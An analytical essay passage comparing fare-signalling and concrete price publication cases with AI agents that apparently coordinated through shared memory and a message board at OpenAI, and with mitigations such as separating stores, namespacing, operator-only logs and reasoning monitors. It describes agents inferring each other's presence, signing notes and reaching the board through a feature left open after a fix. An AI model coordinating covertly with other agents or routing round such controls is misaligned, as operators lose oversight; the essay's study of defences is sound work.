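Suppose an airline charges $200 on a route and wants every airline to charge $220. If it raises its fare immediately, it loses passengers until the others follow. Instead, it enters a $220 fare that goes on sale in two weeks and gives its $200 fare an end date. Nobody can buy the new fare yet, so the airline loses no passengers by proposing it. The increase goes ahead if the other airlines enter the same fare and dates; otherwise, the airline can postpone or withdraw it.

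An airline could use a note to link two routes. If it disliked a rival's discount on one route, it could cut its own fare on a route that mattered to the rival, then put the same note and end date on its fares for both routes. The rival could infer that one discount would end if the other did. USWest did something very similar with the number 378, except that an end date also works as an offer.

In December 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that ran the database. It said it had found more than 50 incidents and that the practice had cost travellers up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994) compared the entries to "conversations" that conspirators would once have held by telephone. The department wanted to stop the airlines from circulating information about proposed fare changes (Federal Register, 1994). United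 and USAir settled when the department filed the suit, and the others settled in March 1994. The settlements restricted the use of advance dates and linking notes, but the airlines could still see each other's current fares. Because the airlines settled, no court decided whether they had colluded.

Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation and rose again after the settlement. Airlines sold fewer tickets in the affected markets, so a surge in demand is unlikely to have caused the rise. Airlines that meet on many routes can answer a price cut on one route with a cut on another, and Miller found that the effect of this contact also weakened and then recovered. She concludes that the case had at best a temporary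 effect on collusion.

The timing suggests that the airlines were responding to the investigators more than to the new rules. Once they knew what the settlement allowed, the remaining methods may have been enough for them to coordinate. An airline could still raise a fare, see within a day or so whether the others followed, and reverse the increase if they didn't. This is riskier than announcing the increase in advance, but the loss from a day or two of high fares is small. Airlines could also speak in public, and in later years some told investors about "capacity discipline", which means offering fewer seats.

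### Concrete prices made public

Denmark's competition authority changed the medium in the opposite direction. Suppliers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave most customers secret discounts, which averaged 25 to 31% for the two grades in question. The Danish Competition Council thought builders would bargain harder if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect prices from the invoices of 18 production sites in three regions and publish them roughly every quarter under the suppliers' names.

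*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for the two grades then rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2%. Around Aarhus, Denmark, the suppliers' prices also moved closer together. The paper argues that publication let suppliers see each other's real prices, so they could no longer keep discounts secret.

They examined the most obvious alternatives:

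| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A recovery in building | Concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level |
| Too little capacity | In 1987, when production was over 50% higher than in 1994, plants had used about 41% of their capacity and delivery lorries 62% |
| Higher costs | Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper |

The regional pattern also fits their explanation. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published sites supplied nearly the whole local market. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half the sites, and in Northern Jutland, where the sites were too far apart to compete much. In a working-paper version of the study, the researchers add that the prices of several unpublished grades moved with general inflation. A building boom or a rise in costs should have affected those grades too.

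This case has the best evidence of the three, because the change in prices was large and the unpublished grades provide a comparison. But the supplier-by-supplier prices begin in January 1994, so they show almost nothing about the period before publication. The six sites around Aarhus also make up about 70% of the price index, so the national figure largely describes one area. Publication may also have raised prices without any coordination between suppliers, because a supplier who gives one builder a large discount has more to lose if other builders can find out and ask for the same.

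The Council published its last figures in April 1996 and formally ended the scheme that December. It concluded that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen. It didn't publish what happened to prices afterwards, which would have been a useful test.

The suppliers usually saw each other's prices three months late, and this doesn't seem to have helped customers. In the umbrella example, matching the high price pays as long as a euro earned after the rival notices a cut is worth at least 47 cents today. A company that expects to stay in business values a euro three months away at far more than 47 cents. Delay is therefore a weak obstacle to high prices among long-lived sellers, though it could be a strong one among software agents that run for an hour.

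### Separating, namespacing and logging

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson and colleagues advise operators to separate, namespace and log any state that agents share. Separating a store changes who can read it, and this is the only one of the six changes that their experiment tested directly. Once the stores were separated, agents that needed each other's results never succeeded together. But those agents had only four operations and nowhere else to write, while an agent with a temporary folder, a repository and a web browser could try writing there instead.

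Namespacing gives each agent its own set of names, so two agents can both save an entry called "eighth_term" without one replacing the other. This would have prevented the accidental contact between agents X and Y in the Tampere experiment. Agents can still deliberately read each other's entries unless the operator also blocks access to other agents' names. If the names remain visible, namespacing could make coordination easier. The Tampere agents saw entries without authors and hardly ever mentioned other agents, but an agent that saw an entry under "agent-2" could infer that another agent was present.

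An operator needs to know who wrote each log entry, but the agents usually don't, so that information is safest in a log that only the operator can read. The auctions support this by analogy, since companies needed names to choose whom to punish. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI agents, and it would work less well with them because an agent that can write free text can sign its notes, as the agents at OpenAI did.

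The case for short lists of options also rests on analogy. An operator could replace free-text labels on a ticket board with five fixed ones, much as the FCC replaced typed bids with a menu. But T-Mobile sent a message just by making an unexpected bid, and agents could similarly draw attention by taking an unexpected ticket. A menu isn't possible where the agents' product is itself text or code.

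### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI ran its own package service partly so that agents would not have to contact public sites directly. It made its first changes on July 5 and 6, after the crash, removing the shared login from new research work and narrowing the kinds of request that agents could make. But the board returned on July 8 through another feature of the service, which the changes had left open to writing.

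OpenAI announced changes in late August that go further. The company is putting agents' work in more isolated sandboxes and has added barriers between riskier work and the internet, so that a breach of one service doesn't give access to the others. It is also investing in automated tests of those barriers. Software must now monitor the written reasoning in every training run or evaluation that uses tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

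The last rule addresses a problem that logs cannot fix, because OpenAI's staff had seen board activity in May and June but had not understood its importance. It is too early to judge the other changes from the announcement, and OpenAI made so many at once that it would be hard to credit any one of them. The failure of the July repair is firmer evidence, though it is a single case.

### What separation costs

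A shared store saves agents from repeating each other's work. Suppose 50 agents need the same test data, which takes ten minutes to prepare. With a shared store, one agent prepares it and the others fetch it. With separate stores, each agent prepares its own copy. They may finish just as soon, because they can work in parallel, but the operator pays for 500 minutes of computing time instead of ten.

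The loss is greater when agents need results that they can't produce themselves. In the Tampere experiment, one agent read C_B from the store and multiplied. This was both the reuse that an operator might want and the coordination that they might fear, so no setting of the store could have allowed one and blocked the other.

Delay has a similar drawback. When Mao and colleagues let their programming agents share results only after completing a subtask, two agents were slightly slower than one. The experiment tested only agents that were supposed to cooperate, but it is reasonable to guess that delay would hinder unwanted coordination equally.

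One compromise is to let each agent read a common collection that the operator has approved, but write only to its own store. Agents can still reuse software packages and test data, but they can't share what they discover during the run unless someone reviews those results and adds them to the collection. Review takes time and catches little if the reviewer never asks for a correction, as happened in Jiang and Lysenko's study. The collection must also hide what other agents have fetched, because one of OpenAI's agents used that information to work out that other agents were present.

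The response seriously disrupted OpenAI's own work. OpenAI paused some of its training to strengthen security, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These delays resulted from the whole response, and separating the agents was only part of it. OpenAI doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself and continues to build systems in which they work together. The operator of such a system has to decide which agents belong to the same team, because agents that are meant to work together need a shared store.

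### Coordination that moves elsewhere

AT&T wrote a market number into a bid early in the 1996 auction, but later retaliated three times without including one, before the FCC had changed any rule. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that AT&T didn't want to attract the FCC's attention.

Bidders, airlines and AI agents all still had a reason to coordinate after losing one channel, so removing the reason may work better than removing the channel. In the 1996 auction, signalling companies gained least on the licences with the most competition, and Cramton and Schwartz recommend attracting more bidders. For OpenAI's agents, the nearest equivalent is to remove impossible tasks or reward agents for reporting them. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken. The comparison is loose because a company signals to get a licence for less money, while an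 agent that keeps working on an impossible task may only be following habits from its training.

An operator who checks only the old channel can't tell whether coordination has stopped or moved to another one. Miller measured fares, but if she had counted the airlines' linking notes instead, the settlement might have looked like a success. An operator of AI agents could likewise check outcomes by planting pairs of tasks that no agent can finish without another's result. If both agents in a pair still succeed after the redesign, they have found another medium.
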